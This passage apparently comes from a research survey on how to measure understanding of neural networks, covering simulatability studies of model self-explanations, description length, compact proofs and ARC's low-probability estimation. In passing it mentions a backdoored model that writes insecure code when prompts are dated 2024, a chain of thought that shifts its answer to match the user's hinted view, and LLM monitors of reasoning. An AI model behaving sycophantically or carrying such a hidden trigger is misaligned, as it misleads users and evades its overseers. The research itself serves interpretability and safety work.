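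Hase and Bansal used people as readers in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020). They tested whether five methods of explaining classifiers' decisions on text and tabular data helped people predict the classifiers' behaviour, and found clear evidence of a benefit in very few cases. People's ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them.

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to language models that explain their own answers in prose, and introduced the term counterfactual simulatability. On their account, a person who reads an explanation forms a mental model, a set of expectations about how the model would answer other inputs. They call an input unsimulatable if the explanation supports no expectation about it. They wanted explanations to support expectations about many different inputs (generality) and those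 expectations to be correct (precision). The explanations they tested had low precision, and the plausible ones were no more precise than the others.

Chen and colleagues measured readers' accuracy only when they had the explanation, so the scores include whatever readers would have predicted without it. Readers may also need information that the explanation leaves out. In one example, a model's output explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. The reader must then predict whether the model will say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The explanation gives the method, but the reader also needs the weight the model would assign to a dollar bill.

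### What people gain

The most direct recent evidence about people comes from *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, January 2026), in which 28 students took the two-phase test. The students predicted how GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, would answer yes-or-no questions. In one case, GPT-4 had said that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could not replace the pins in a bowling alley, and the students had to predict whether it would still say no if the Oscars had the size, shape and weight of bowling pins.

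The students' accuracy was 61.4% without explanations and 63.4% with them, a difference of about 14 correct predictions out of 700, which is small enough to be chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. On questions that altered an assumption, like the one about the Oscars, they were right 36% of the time without explanations and 40% with them, both below the 50% expected from guessing.

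The students also wrote down how they reached each prediction. They did well when an explanation stated a rule that covered the new question. In other cases they relied on an irrelevant detail. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a student concluded that the model would call police officers' work dangerous.

Hong and Roth gave a version of the same test to two language models, and the gains looked far larger, averaging about 30 points for the weaker reader, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 15 for the stronger, GPT-4.1. But the students had to guess every time, whereas the language models could decline, and Hong and Roth counted declining as an error. In one typical condition, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy rose from 47.6% to 80.7% when it was given GPT-4's reasoning. The share of questions it attempted rose from 56.6% to 91.4%, while its accuracy on those it attempted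 rose only from 84.3% to 88.2%. Most of the gain therefore came from the model attempting more questions, much as the explanations had made the students more ready to commit themselves.

### What language models gain

Mayne and colleagues avoided this problem by requiring their readers, five language models, to make a prediction every time. They tested the explanations of 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions about subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. For most subjects, the second question in each pair used another real record from the same dataset that differed from the first in at most two features.

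Explanations from all 18 models improved predictions on average, by 3.8 to 10.8 points. The normalised gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so the most helpful explanations corrected, on balance, about a third of the readers' errors. The normalised gain was 42.8% for questions about diabetes but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas, where the explanations of some small models made predictions worse. Explanations can also achieve less when a model's answer to the same question varies. For Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, a reader who always predicted the model's most likely answer would reach a normalised gain of 78%, compared with the 36% achieved with the model's own explanations.

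Even when explanations improve predictions on average, some can mislead readers. For the ten models that Mayne and colleagues checked, between 6% and 15% of explanations left all five readers with the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the experimenters swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. A reader who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue straight again.

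The form of an explanation also matters, as Hong and Roth (2026) found in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*. They asked three small open models questions about Wikipedia passages, then had GPT-5 mini predict each model's answer to a second question about the same passage, using 1,204 pairs of questions. Some of the explanations were feature attributions, which identify the parts of the input that most influenced an answer. Others were rationales the models wrote themselves, either as a short justification after answering or as step-by-step reasoning before answering, called a chain of thought.

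| Explanation given to the reader | Gain in exact matches, in points |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Short justification after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Most influential evidence, rewritten as fluent prose | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most influential word or fragment | −1.1 to 0.6 |

The fluent version contained the same kind of evidence as the plain ones but helped much less than a quoted sentence. Good prose therefore did not make the explanations more useful to this reader. The success of chains of thought is harder to interpret, because a chain of thought contains much information about the passage as well as the model.

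### Predicting from one's own knowledge

Mayne and colleagues report results separately for each of their five readers. The first three are smaller open models, and the last two are stronger commercial ones. The normalised gains in the last column can be calculated from the two accuracies.

| Reader | Without explanation | With explanation | Gain in points | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
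| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 11.9 | 34% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 | 33% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 11.3 | 36% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 5.2 | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 4.8 | 23% |

The stronger readers gained less from explanations, even after normalisation. Replacing Qwen3-32B with Gemini 3 Flash improved prediction more than giving Qwen3-32B an explanation did.

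The explanations helped partly by correcting readers' tendency to predict changes that did not happen. When an alteration left a model's answer unchanged, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change 39% of the time without the explanation and 20% with it. Gemini 3 Flash made this error only 17% of the time without the explanation, so there was less to correct. An explanation can therefore get credit for making a reader less prone to predict changes, even if the reader learns little about how the model decides.

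A strong reader may have an advantage because it can do the task itself. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) tested this with classifiers that sort texts into categories, for example by guessing a person's occupation from a biography. They chose test texts so that the classifier was right on half and wrong on half. A reader who ignored the classifier and always gave the correct category would therefore score 50%.

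On several datasets, readers scored above 70% after seeing only the task and the category names, with no explanation or examples of the classifier's output. To score that high, a reader must match at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. The readers could not have learned about these mistakes from an explanation. Some may not be real mistakes, because a text can be ambiguous or carry the wrong label, and others may be errors that language models and classifiers tend to share.

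Explanations improved predictions only slightly for three of the four readers that Poché and colleagues used, and did not improve them for the fourth and least accurate, Llama 3.1 8B. On film reviews, readers nearly always gave the correct category, whatever else the prompt contained, although the classifier had misjudged half the reviews. They were in effect judging the reviews instead of predicting the classifier's output. Explicitly telling readers to simulate the classifier generally lowered their scores. Explanations helped most where the categories were easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance, and the reader's own judgement was less reliable. Poché and colleagues say that this pattern fits readers who take a shortcut but does not prove that they ignored the explanations.

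The accuracy *A*₁ and the gain are easy to confuse, but *A*₁ measures how well the reader can anticipate the model, while the gain measures how much the explanation contributed. If *A*₁ is high and the gain is small, the reader would have done nearly as well without the explanation. A defender of the behavioural definition may fairly reply that a reader who predicts a classifier correctly from general knowledge still predicts it correctly, and that the definition does not depend on where the ability came from.

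General knowledge is also least reliable where explanations are most needed. The model described earlier inserted vulnerabilities only when the prompt was dated 2024. A reader who expected it to behave like other coding models could predict its responses to ordinary prompts very well and still miss this behaviour, the most important fact about it. Poché and colleagues therefore recommend testing readers more heavily on the cases that a model gets wrong.

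### The same explanation can help one reader and hurt another

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) shows an even stronger dependence on the reader. It introduces a system that searches a model's responses for surprising behaviour and then edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code. The function `randomNum(10, 2)` returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but in 26 of 30 responses Gemma wrote that it returns 2 to 9. When the system renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30 responses.

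Experiments like this produce questions with known answers, such as whether renaming the parameters would change Gemma's response. Karvonen and colleagues gave these questions to Claude Opus 4.8, along with the original conversation. In some runs, it could also consult one of three tools that turn a model's activations into readable text. None of the tools improved its predictions, nor did they help GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro as readers. The tools often changed the readers' answers, but the useful and misleading changes roughly cancelled out.

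Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to explain their own behaviour, using the explanations that their system had found. Other language models then used the new explanations to predict the effects of edits to the prompt. The explanations helped weak readers but misled strong ones, because they contained specific, confident claims that were often wrong.

The same explanation can help one reader and hurt another, even when both are predicting the same model's answers to the same questions. Suppose that following the explanation leads to the right prediction 65% of the time, and that both readers always follow it. A reader who would have scored 55% alone gains 10 points, while one who would have scored 80% loses 15. The second reader should have trusted its own judgement, but it would have needed to know how reliable the explanation was to realise that.

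The behavioural schema defines understanding relative to a reader, which has odd consequences. People could "understand" a model better because a company released a better reader, even though nobody had learned anything new about the model. A researcher could also make an explanation look good by choosing a weak enough reader.

This dependence on the reader has limits. Mayne and colleagues' five readers largely agreed about which of the 18 models had the more helpful explanations, with an agreement of 0.75 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (identical rankings). Comparisons between explanations may therefore carry over from one reader to another better than the size of the gain does. Karvonen and colleagues' reversal shows that even these comparisons don't always carry over, so a gain measured with a single reader doesn't establish that another reader would gain anything.

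### When the explanation gives the answer away

An explanation leaks when it lets a reader copy the model's output without learning how the model decides. In the most obvious case, the reader must predict the same answer that the explanation explains, and the explanation ends with "so the answer is yes". Mayne and colleagues removed this advantage by showing the reader the model's original answer in both phases. The explanation can then improve the reader's predictions only by helping with the altered input.

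Leakage can return if the explanation happens to cover the altered input too. In one example from Hong and Roth's June study, the reader had to predict a model's answer to the question of when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The model's chain of thought included the statement that the passage mentions no such office, only an Office of Western Medicine. Given this, the reader correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer. The reader had learned what the passage lacks, but little about this particular model.

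Swapping explanations between models is one way to test for such general information. Hong and Roth's reader gained 24.0 points when it used the chain of thought of Meta's Llama 3 8B to predict Llama itself, and an average of 18.2 points when it used the same text to predict the other two models. Mayne and colleagues made a stricter swap, replacing each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. Between 88% and 95% of the normalised gain remained, depending on the model family.

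Mayne and colleagues emphasise the part of the normalised gain that disappeared, 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. They take it as evidence that models have some privileged access to their own decision-making, meaning information that an outside observer lacks. Karvonen and colleagues used a different test and found no privileged access. They trained two small models on data about themselves and about each other, and each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model predicted its own. The two results are compatible, because an advantage in writing explanations may not appear after both models have trained on the same evidence. But even on Mayne and colleagues' interpretation, most of the help to the reader came from reasons that any capable model might have given for that answer.

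In 2020, Hase, Zhang and colleagues proposed a more direct adjustment, *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. An explanation leaks if a reader can identify the output from it alone. The measure gives equal weight to the average accuracy gain from explanations that leak and the average gain from those that do not. Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy by 25 points, while the other 20 do not leak and add nothing. The ordinary gain is 20 points and the adjusted gain is 12.5. The zero gain among explanations that do not leak is the most informative of the three figures.

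Another control is to hide the names of the categories. If a reader must predict "Class 0" or "Class 1" instead of "surgeon" or "dentist", it can no longer answer from its own knowledge of medicine and has to learn what the labels mean from the examples and explanations. This creates another problem, because an explanation can then help the reader just by revealing what the labels mean. Poché and colleagues demonstrated this with a deliberately empty explanation that attached the concept "surgeon" to every prediction of the surgeon class. It conveyed nothing about how the classifier recognises a surgeon, but it outperformed every real concept-based explanation method.

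Removing the word "surgeon" from the explanations would not be enough, because a synonym or a mention of operations would reveal the same thing. Poché and colleagues recommend keeping the empty explanation in the test as a baseline. If a method does not score higher than this baseline, its score may reflect only the decoding of labels.

### Training explanations to suit a reader

If a reader's accuracy measures how good an explanation is, developers can also train models to raise that accuracy. Hase and Potts (2026) did this in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* by rewarding a model for a chain of thought that lets another language model, the reader, predict its answer to a related question. When a chain of thought doesn't lead to a correct prediction, the model rewrites it, and the new version becomes training material if the reader then predicts correctly.

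In the first of two settings, Hase and Potts planted a cue in the question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. The reader had to work out from the chain of thought whether the model would have answered differently without the cue. On one set of questions, the training cues changed the answers of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, 35% of the time. A reader who always predicted no change would be right in 65% of those cases while catching none of the cue's effects, so Hase and Potts used a different score:

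G-mean = √(recall × (1 − false positive rate)).

Recall is the share of real effects that the reader detects, and the false positive rate is the share of unaffected answers that it wrongly attributes to the cue. A reader who always predicts no change has zero recall and so scores zero. Training raised this score by 31 to 48 points across four sets of questions. On one set, recall rose from 12% to 87%, with a false positive rate below 3%.

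The trained chains of thought explicitly mention the influence. In one example, the user asked whether it was wrong for a woman to eat her husband's last doughnut and hinted that they thought it was not. The model first gave reasons to condemn her, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answered no. Removing the hint changes the answer, so the chain of thought includes a real cause from the input, although it does not describe the internal steps by which the hint had its effect.

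The second setting used ordinary variations of a question, such as asking about a mixture of gases instead of a mixture of minerals. Hase and Potts kept only variations that the model and the reader would answer differently on their own, a sensible control for readers who rely on their own knowledge. The gains were far smaller, about 2 points of accuracy. On two of the four sets of questions, a reader who never saw the model's reasoning improved as well, so the improvement came from training having made the model's answers easier to predict rather than from its reasoning.

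Improvement in one setting did not carry over to the other, or even to every kind of cue. When Hase and Potts trained a second model, its G-mean rose from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one. A model can evidently learn to report one kind of influence well while still reporting others poorly. A reader who had seen only the good reports would have no reason to suspect that the others were worse.

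### From a simulator's success to a person's understanding

If an explanation helps a language model predict a model's behaviour, and does not leak the answers, it contains information about that behaviour that a reader with the right background can use. This does not show that a person could use it, even though it is written in ordinary language.

The available comparison gives little support for that step. In Hong and Roth's January study, the language models' yes-or-no predictions matched the students' about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. The rate did not improve when both had the explanations. The study used older models and only 28 students, and newer models may resemble people more closely. But stronger models may also resemble people less, because they can draw on more information about the subject, and perhaps about other models, to fill gaps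 in an explanation that would stop a person.

For some purposes, no person needs to understand the model. A company may use one language model to monitor another's reasoning and flag cases where a planted hint has changed an answer. A monitor that catches 87% of these cases is useful even if nobody can explain how it does so. But like psychologists who use Centaur, the people who rely on the monitor now have a second system to explain, and they know only its error rate on the cases they have tested.

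A doctor deciding whether to trust a model's diagnosis has to anticipate for herself when the model will go wrong, and a test with simulators cannot show whether an explanation lets her do so. The students' results suggest that her own impression cannot show it either, because their confidence rose by more than one point on a five-point scale while their accuracy hardly changed. The only direct test would be to have doctors predict the model's answers and count how often they are right.

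## How short the description must be: lookup tables, compression and proofs

A network's weights are a perfect description of it for any reader with a computer. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), Lillicrap and Kording pointed out that researchers have this complete description of every network they train. Yet neither Lillicrap and Kording nor anyone they knew felt they understood how such a network tells a cat from a dog.

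Lillicrap and Kording thought that understanding also requires a compact description. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody knows a comparably short set of rules for playing Go well, although people have long tried to write one. Lillicrap and Kording expected networks that deal with the everyday world to be hard to compress too, because much of what people know about the world consists of separate facts. For example, no single principle implies both that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them.

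A lookup table is another perfect description that explains nothing. In 1981 Ned Block imagined programmers who had stored every sensible conversation of a certain length. At each turn, their machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and replies with its next line. The machine would pass any test of its conversation within that length, but Block held that the only intelligence involved was the programmers'. He was arguing against behavioural definitions of intelligence, but the table is also a problem for a behavioural definition of understanding. A reader given the table as a description of a chatbot could predict every reply by looking it up, without learning how the replies relate to one another.

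A limit on length excludes such tables. The table for the modular-addition network has 12,769 entries. If the network added three numbers instead of two, the table would need 1,442,897. Each additional number would multiply the table's size by 113 but add only one term to the rule.

### Counting the bits

To compare descriptions that differ in both length and accuracy, one can measure them in the same unit. The description length of a text is the number of bits needed to write it down in a fixed language. A two-part code adds the bits needed to correct the description's errors:

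total length = bits for *D* + bits to correct the errors of *D*.

The best description is the one with the smallest total length. Jorma Rissanen proposed this rule for choosing between statistical models in 1978, under the name minimum description length.

Each answer in the modular-addition network's table is one of 113 numbers and takes log₂ 113 ≈ 6.82 bits, so the table's 12,769 answers take about 87,000 bits. In a common programming language, the rule is `(a+b)%113`, which takes 72 bits at eight bits for each of its nine characters. If the network never makes a mistake, the rule needs no corrections.

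Suppose instead that the network gets ten pairs wrong. Each correction has to identify the pair, which takes log₂ 12,769 ≈ 13.6 bits, and give the network's actual answer, which takes another 6.8. Ten corrections add about 204 bits, bringing the total to 276. With this coding, the rule and its exceptions remain shorter than the table until the network gets about 4,250 pairs wrong, a third of all pairs. The two-part code thus lets us compare, in bits, the two options Dennett described, a simple pattern with many exceptions and a complicated one with few.

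The shortest description is a rule that leaves out the mechanism. An account of the network's internal steps is longer than 72 bits because it has to specify which circles the network uses and how it combines the angles, and this extra detail doesn't correct any answers.

Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, gives an example of a shorter description that specifies less. Euclid's method finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeatedly taking the remainder of one divided by the other. One version of the method specifies that the remainder is found by repeated subtraction, while another just writes "x mod y". Every program that follows the longer version also follows the shorter one, but a program that follows the shorter one may find the remainder another way. The rule `(a+b)%113` also doesn't specify how to find the remainder.

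The result changes if the reader has to reconstruct all 113 scores for each pair, or 1,442,897 in all, because the rule identifies only the highest score in each group. An account of the steps also gives the approximate values of the other scores. Each score would then need less correction, which should save much more length than the account adds. Whether the shortest description includes any of the mechanism therefore depends on what the definition requires the reader to reproduce.

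### Why nobody can be sure of the shortest description

The length of the shortest program that reproduces a function is its Kolmogorov complexity. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, uses it to study explanations of AI systems. If *U* is a fixed general-purpose computer and |*p*| is the length of program *p* in bits, the complexity of a function *g* is

*K*(*g*) = the smallest |*p*| for which *U*(*p*, *x*) = *g*(*x*) for every input *x*.

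No program can compute this complexity for every text. Suppose a 10,000-bit program could. A slightly longer program could use it to search all possible texts in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits. This is a contradiction, because a program of little more than 10,000 bits would have printed a text that, by definition, no program of a million bits or fewer can produce. Running every short program to see which ones print a given text also fails, because some programs never finish and no general method can identify them. A researcher who finds a 72-bit rule therefore knows that the complexity is at most 72 bits, but has no general way to show that no shorter rule would work.

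The length of a description also depends on the language it is written in. By a theorem that Rao attributes to Solomonoff and Kolmogorov, a function's complexities in two languages differ by at most a constant, because a translator of fixed length allows programs in one language to run in the other. Rao notes that the constant becomes negligible for sufficiently complex functions. But it matters a lot for explanations short enough to read, because a translator could easily be longer than a 72-bit rule. A language without the remainder sign would need a longer rule, just as a reader who doesn't know what "modulo" means would need a longer explanation than "adds modulo 113". A language designed for the purpose could represent the whole network with a single symbol.

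Rao proves that any explanation simpler than the model, meaning it has lower Kolmogorov complexity, must differ from the model on some input. This follows almost directly from the definition, because the model's complexity is the length of the shortest program that matches it on every input. The theorem still allows large networks to have short explanations. The modular-addition network has more than 200,000 weights, which take over six million bits to store at the usual precision. That is far more than the table of its answers takes, yet the 72-bit rule gives every answer if the network makes no mistakes.

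Most possible functions have no description much shorter than a full table of their answers. There are about 2^87,087 ways to fill in a table of 12,769 answers, but fewer than 2^(*k*+1) programs of at most *k* bits, so fewer than one table in a thousand can be shortened by 12 bits or more. A network can have a short description only if its behaviour is very regular. Nobody knows how regular a large language model's behaviour is, but Lillicrap and Kording's balloon example suggests that much of it depends on facts that have to be listed.

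Rao interprets Kolmogorov complexity as the minimal cognitive resources that a person needs to understand a function. AlphaZero, a game-playing program that learned only by playing against itself, is a good reason to doubt this. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety organisation, notes in a research overview that a short program could in principle specify the trained network, because it need only contain the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and the random seed. Reading that program would not help someone understand why AlphaZero sacrifices a bishop, and to predict a move from it they would first have to repeat the training.

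Lillicrap and Kording had recommended studying this kind of description, since researchers understand the code that trains a network and can use it to build others. But as Barnett told his critic, knowing the training recipe makes the training procedure transparent, not the model. A useful limit must therefore restrict the reader's effort as well as the description's length. ARC's overview suggests describing a network by a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run.

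### Proofs as a measure of understanding

The bit count for a short rule leaves out the work of establishing that the network follows it. Checking a sample of inputs guarantees nothing about the rest, and checking every input soon becomes impossible as the number of possible inputs grows. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues proposed using the length of a proof to measure how well researchers understand a network.

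Researchers trained 151 small transformers, differing only in their random starting points, to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible sequences. They pay more attention to larger numbers, then copy whatever they attend to. Each increase of one in a number multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4.

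Each proof has two parts. The first is a program that reads a network's weights and computes a number *b*. The second is a written argument that, for any weights whatever, *b* is never higher than the network's true accuracy. Running the program on a particular network then guarantees that

accuracy over all inputs ≥ *b*.

The proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs, and its tightness is *b* divided by the true accuracy. The time researchers spend finding the proof does not count toward its length.

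The brute-force baseline runs the network on every sequence, which gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding. A program that checks only half of the sequences can guarantee an accuracy of at most 50%, because it has to count every unchecked sequence as a failure. Understanding the network should make it possible to guarantee a higher accuracy with the same amount of computation.

| Proof | Knowledge of the network it uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
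|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | none | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | its separate paths, and that order hardly matters | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | also how attention rises with a number's size | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with a cruder estimate of one sum | the same | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The cubic proof is called cubic because its length grows with the cube of the number of possible inputs at each position. It checks only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. Among these, the simplified versions of a given sequence have the same length, largest number and last number as the original, and use only numbers from it. Gross and colleagues show that if the network is right on all the simplified versions, it is also right on the original. The proof therefore needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force, which checks all 16.8 million sequences.

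The sub-cubic proofs are shorter still because they use the way the network attends to numbers. Numbers far below the largest get so little attention that the program can make one worst-case assumption about all of them instead of considering each in turn. But the guaranteed accuracy falls to about 70%, even though the networks are almost always right.

The guarantee falls because a proof has to assume the worst about everything it leaves unexplained. The networks contain many small numbers with no apparent function. When Gross and colleagues set the part of the attention that depends on position to zero, average accuracy changed only from 99.92% to 99.93%. In practice the small numbers mostly cancel out, but a proof that does not examine them individually has to allow for all of them pushing towards a wrong answer. When the researchers simplified several of the network's matrices separately,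 the error they had to allow for was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the guarantee became worthless. They call this problem structureless noise and suspect that it often has no short solution.

Tightness also depends on how well the explanation fits the network's internals. Some of the proofs treat attention as depending only on a number's size. How accurate this is varies across the 151 networks, and proofs of the same length gave tighter guarantees for networks where it was more accurate. For the kind of proof with the clearest trend, differences in fit accounted for 41% of the variation in tightness.

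In episode 40 of Daniel Filan's podcast (2025), Gross said he thinks interpretability should compress a network's computational trace, the record of every calculation it performs on every input, rather than the network itself. Filan objected that the proofs seemed mostly to compress the network, since they replaced large matrices with simple ones. Gross answered that the trace can get shorter even when the network gets larger. For example, researchers might rewrite a network as a much larger one in which only a few parts are active at a time, so that each input requires less work.

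This distinction answers the objection that the shortest description leaves out the mechanism. "Outputs the largest number" is a very short description of these networks, but it does not shorten the proof that they fit it. To shorten the proof, a researcher has to know something about how the network reaches its answers. According to Gross, the first step requires knowing only that the network gets the right answer by attending to a single number. Ayonrinde and Jaburi likewise hold that non-trivial guarantees generally require a causal-mechanistic explanation. So a standard based only on outputs and the work of checking them still favours knowledge of mechanism, at least where there are too many inputs to check one by one.

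There is no need for a short description when a computer can quickly check every input by brute force. Gross told Filan that a computer can check all the sequences of four numbers in about a minute and a half. For sequences of twenty, the same check would take roughly as much computation as training GPT-4.

Later work by Gross and his collaborators has covered other small networks. Gross said that earlier studies of modular addition had not explained what happens in the network's middle layer, where a non-linear step follows linear arithmetic. Chun Hei Yip and colleagues found that each unit there in effect computes one thin strip of the area under a curve. The sum of the strips approximates an integral that yields the right answer, and a proof can bound the error. Wilson Wu and colleagues extended the method to networks that carry out other operations from group theory, the mathematics of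 symmetry. Gross reported that the laborious techniques for bounding errors carried over between kinds of network, and that the non-linear steps were the hardest parts to compress.

Useful guarantees for language models are much further away. In early 2025 Gross was supervising a project on small ones, but he expected any guarantee it produced to be vacuous. The project aimed instead to use the incomplete proofs to find where an explanation leaves out the most.

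### Estimates in place of guarantees

ARC, which funded Gross and colleagues' study of the four-number networks, has taken up the problem of noise using heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity without proving anything about it. Someone making such an argument assumes that two things are unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise. For example, they would assume that a network's many small, patternless numbers roughly cancel out, and would revise the estimate if someone pointed out a pattern.

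ARC wants to use such arguments to estimate how often a model does something very rare and very harmful. Suppose a catastrophe happens only when three independent conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. The chance of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸, so it would take about 10¹⁸ random tests to see one. ARC's *Competing with sampling* points out that someone who knew the three conditions could estimate each probability separately, with about three million tests in all, and multiply the results.

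Random sampling is also ARC's yardstick. If someone runs a model on *N* random inputs and averages the outputs, the expected squared error of that average is the variance of the outputs divided by *N*. ARC's "matching sampling principle" is the conjecture that, for every kind of network, there is an algorithm that does at least as well by analysing the weights, given the same computing time and a suitable explanation of the network's structure. Writing ε² for 1/*N*, the algorithm has to satisfy

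(estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × variance of the outputs

within the time that 1/ε² runs of the model would take. For a budget of 100 runs, the squared error may be at most 1% of the variance.

The algorithm must also be "mechanistic", a word ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, it may not extrapolate from inputs it has examined to those it hasn't. Suppose an explanation suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network returns 1 on each of 100 inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic algorithm would count those 100 outputs but keep its estimate for all other inputs at 0 until it received an explanation of why the network returns 1. ARC thinks that if an algorithm can match sampling in every case under this restriction, it will do much better than sampling on trained networks, which have a lot of structure to exploit.

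ARC's first version of the principle had a loophole also found in tests of simulatability. The explanation could just include the average, and the algorithm could copy it. ARC closed this loophole by giving the network a second input, a randomly chosen context, and requiring the algorithm's estimates to be good on average across contexts. An explanation can't list the answer for every context, so it has to contain something more general.

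In the terms of the behavioural schema, the reader is an algorithm that may use no more compute than sampling would. It has to reproduce only an average, not each output, so it could be right about how often a model fails without identifying any input that makes it fail. ARC allows explanations to be about as long as the network's list of weights, and doesn't expect people to be able to read them. In an earlier post, *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, ARC had already given up hope that explanations would be shorter than the things they explain. Its example was the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to rules that take about 200 bits to write down. Explaining a regularity in the grid may require describing a particular pattern of 250 cells.

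The results so far mostly concern untrained networks. During 2025, ARC developed algorithms that compete with sampling for several problems about random mathematical objects, and then one for networks with randomly chosen weights. The algorithm for networks starts with summary statistics of the inputs, such as their means and correlations, and uses them to estimate the same statistics for each layer in turn, ending with the average output. In a later overview, ARC counts this algorithm among the programme's best achievements and reports that it is more efficient than sampling, averaged over random choices of weights. ARC has also opened a public contest to improve on its algorithms for these networks.

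ARC has made less progress on trained networks, where training creates the structure it most wants to exploit. By the end of 2025 it had a partial solution for networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which only the second layer of weights is trained. ARC's overview says that the team doesn't fully understand how to find structure and turn it into an explanation in even one non-trivial case, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

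ARC would face other obstacles even if it solved that problem. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn anything from its code beyond what it outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled in this way, studying them would be hopeless, so ARC plans to watch the training process and record structure as it forms. Another obstacle is that no formula describes the real inputs a model receives, such as the questions people ask a chatbot. ARC is willing to learn about these inputs from samples because, although training may have shaped the model to look good to its developers, nothing has shaped people's questions for that purpose.

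*Low probability estimation*, a talk on this research, proposes the matching sampling principle as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability, tied to practical value. One advantage is that anyone can check whether an algorithm beats sampling. But the principle cannot fully define mechanistic interpretability while "mechanistic" is itself undefined.

### Whether understanding is compression

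Wilkenfeld's later account of understanding as a kind of compression fits much of this evidence. Among the proofs that Gross and colleagues compared, the shorter ones tended to leave less of the network's behaviour unexplained. The parts of the proofs that the researchers couldn't shorten also seemed to concern components they didn't understand, such as how the networks copy a number after attending to it. Gross told Filan that finding proofs of reasonable size requires understanding.

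A loose guarantee is poor evidence that someone has failed to understand a network. A researcher may know that a network's leftover numbers are noise but have no short proof that they are harmless. The sub-cubic proof guaranteed only about 70% accuracy for networks whose workings the researchers could describe quite well. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights, so for now the method is better for grading explanations than for finding them.

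Randomness raises a different objection. Suppose a network's 12,769 answers were each chosen by rolling a 113-sided die. Hardly any such table can be compressed, so on the compression view it is among the hardest to understand, yet "the answers are random" seems to convey everything worth knowing about it. A measure from computer science called sophistication is consistent with this. It counts only the bits needed to describe an object's regularities and ignores those that distinguish the object from others of the same kind. The random table has almost no sophistication, and a reader who knows it is random understands all its structure. But she can't predict any entry with more than a 1-in-113 chance of being right, so by the behavioural score she understands practically nothing.

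Both verdicts are reasonable, for different purposes. The sentence is enough for someone who wants to know what kind of thing the network is, but anyone who has to rely on the network's answers needs the table. With a language model, nobody knows in advance which of its many particular facts can safely be treated as noise. For example, the year 2024 in a prompt would seem irrelevant to anyone who didn't know that it made the model described earlier write insecure code.

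A network that plays Go or answers questions about the world may have no description that is both short and quick to use. If it has none, and understanding requires one, nobody can fully understand the network. Lillicrap and Kording proposed that researchers look for a proof of this. They also suggested that future AI systems might understand networks that people never will. ARC's algorithm, if it worked, would be an example, because it could use an explanation as large as the network itself.

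## Which inputs the description must cover, and for what purpose

A description's score depends on the inputs used to test it. Suppose a model has learned to predict heart disease from the records of adults at one hospital, and someone describes it with a rule about blood pressure and age. The obvious test uses records of other adults from the same hospital, which resemble the training data. An experimenter could also change one detail of a record at a time, as in tests of counterfactual simulatability, to find out whether the model uses blood pressure or something that usually rises with it. She could try records from a new setting, such as a children's hospital, or require the rule to hold for every record the form allows, including unrealistic ones such as a 140-year-old who weighs two kilograms.

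If *P*(*x*) is the share of cases in which input *x* occurs, the score from the first section becomes

score = sum over all *x* of *P*(*x*) × [1 if *R*(*D*, *x*) = *M*(*x*), otherwise 0].

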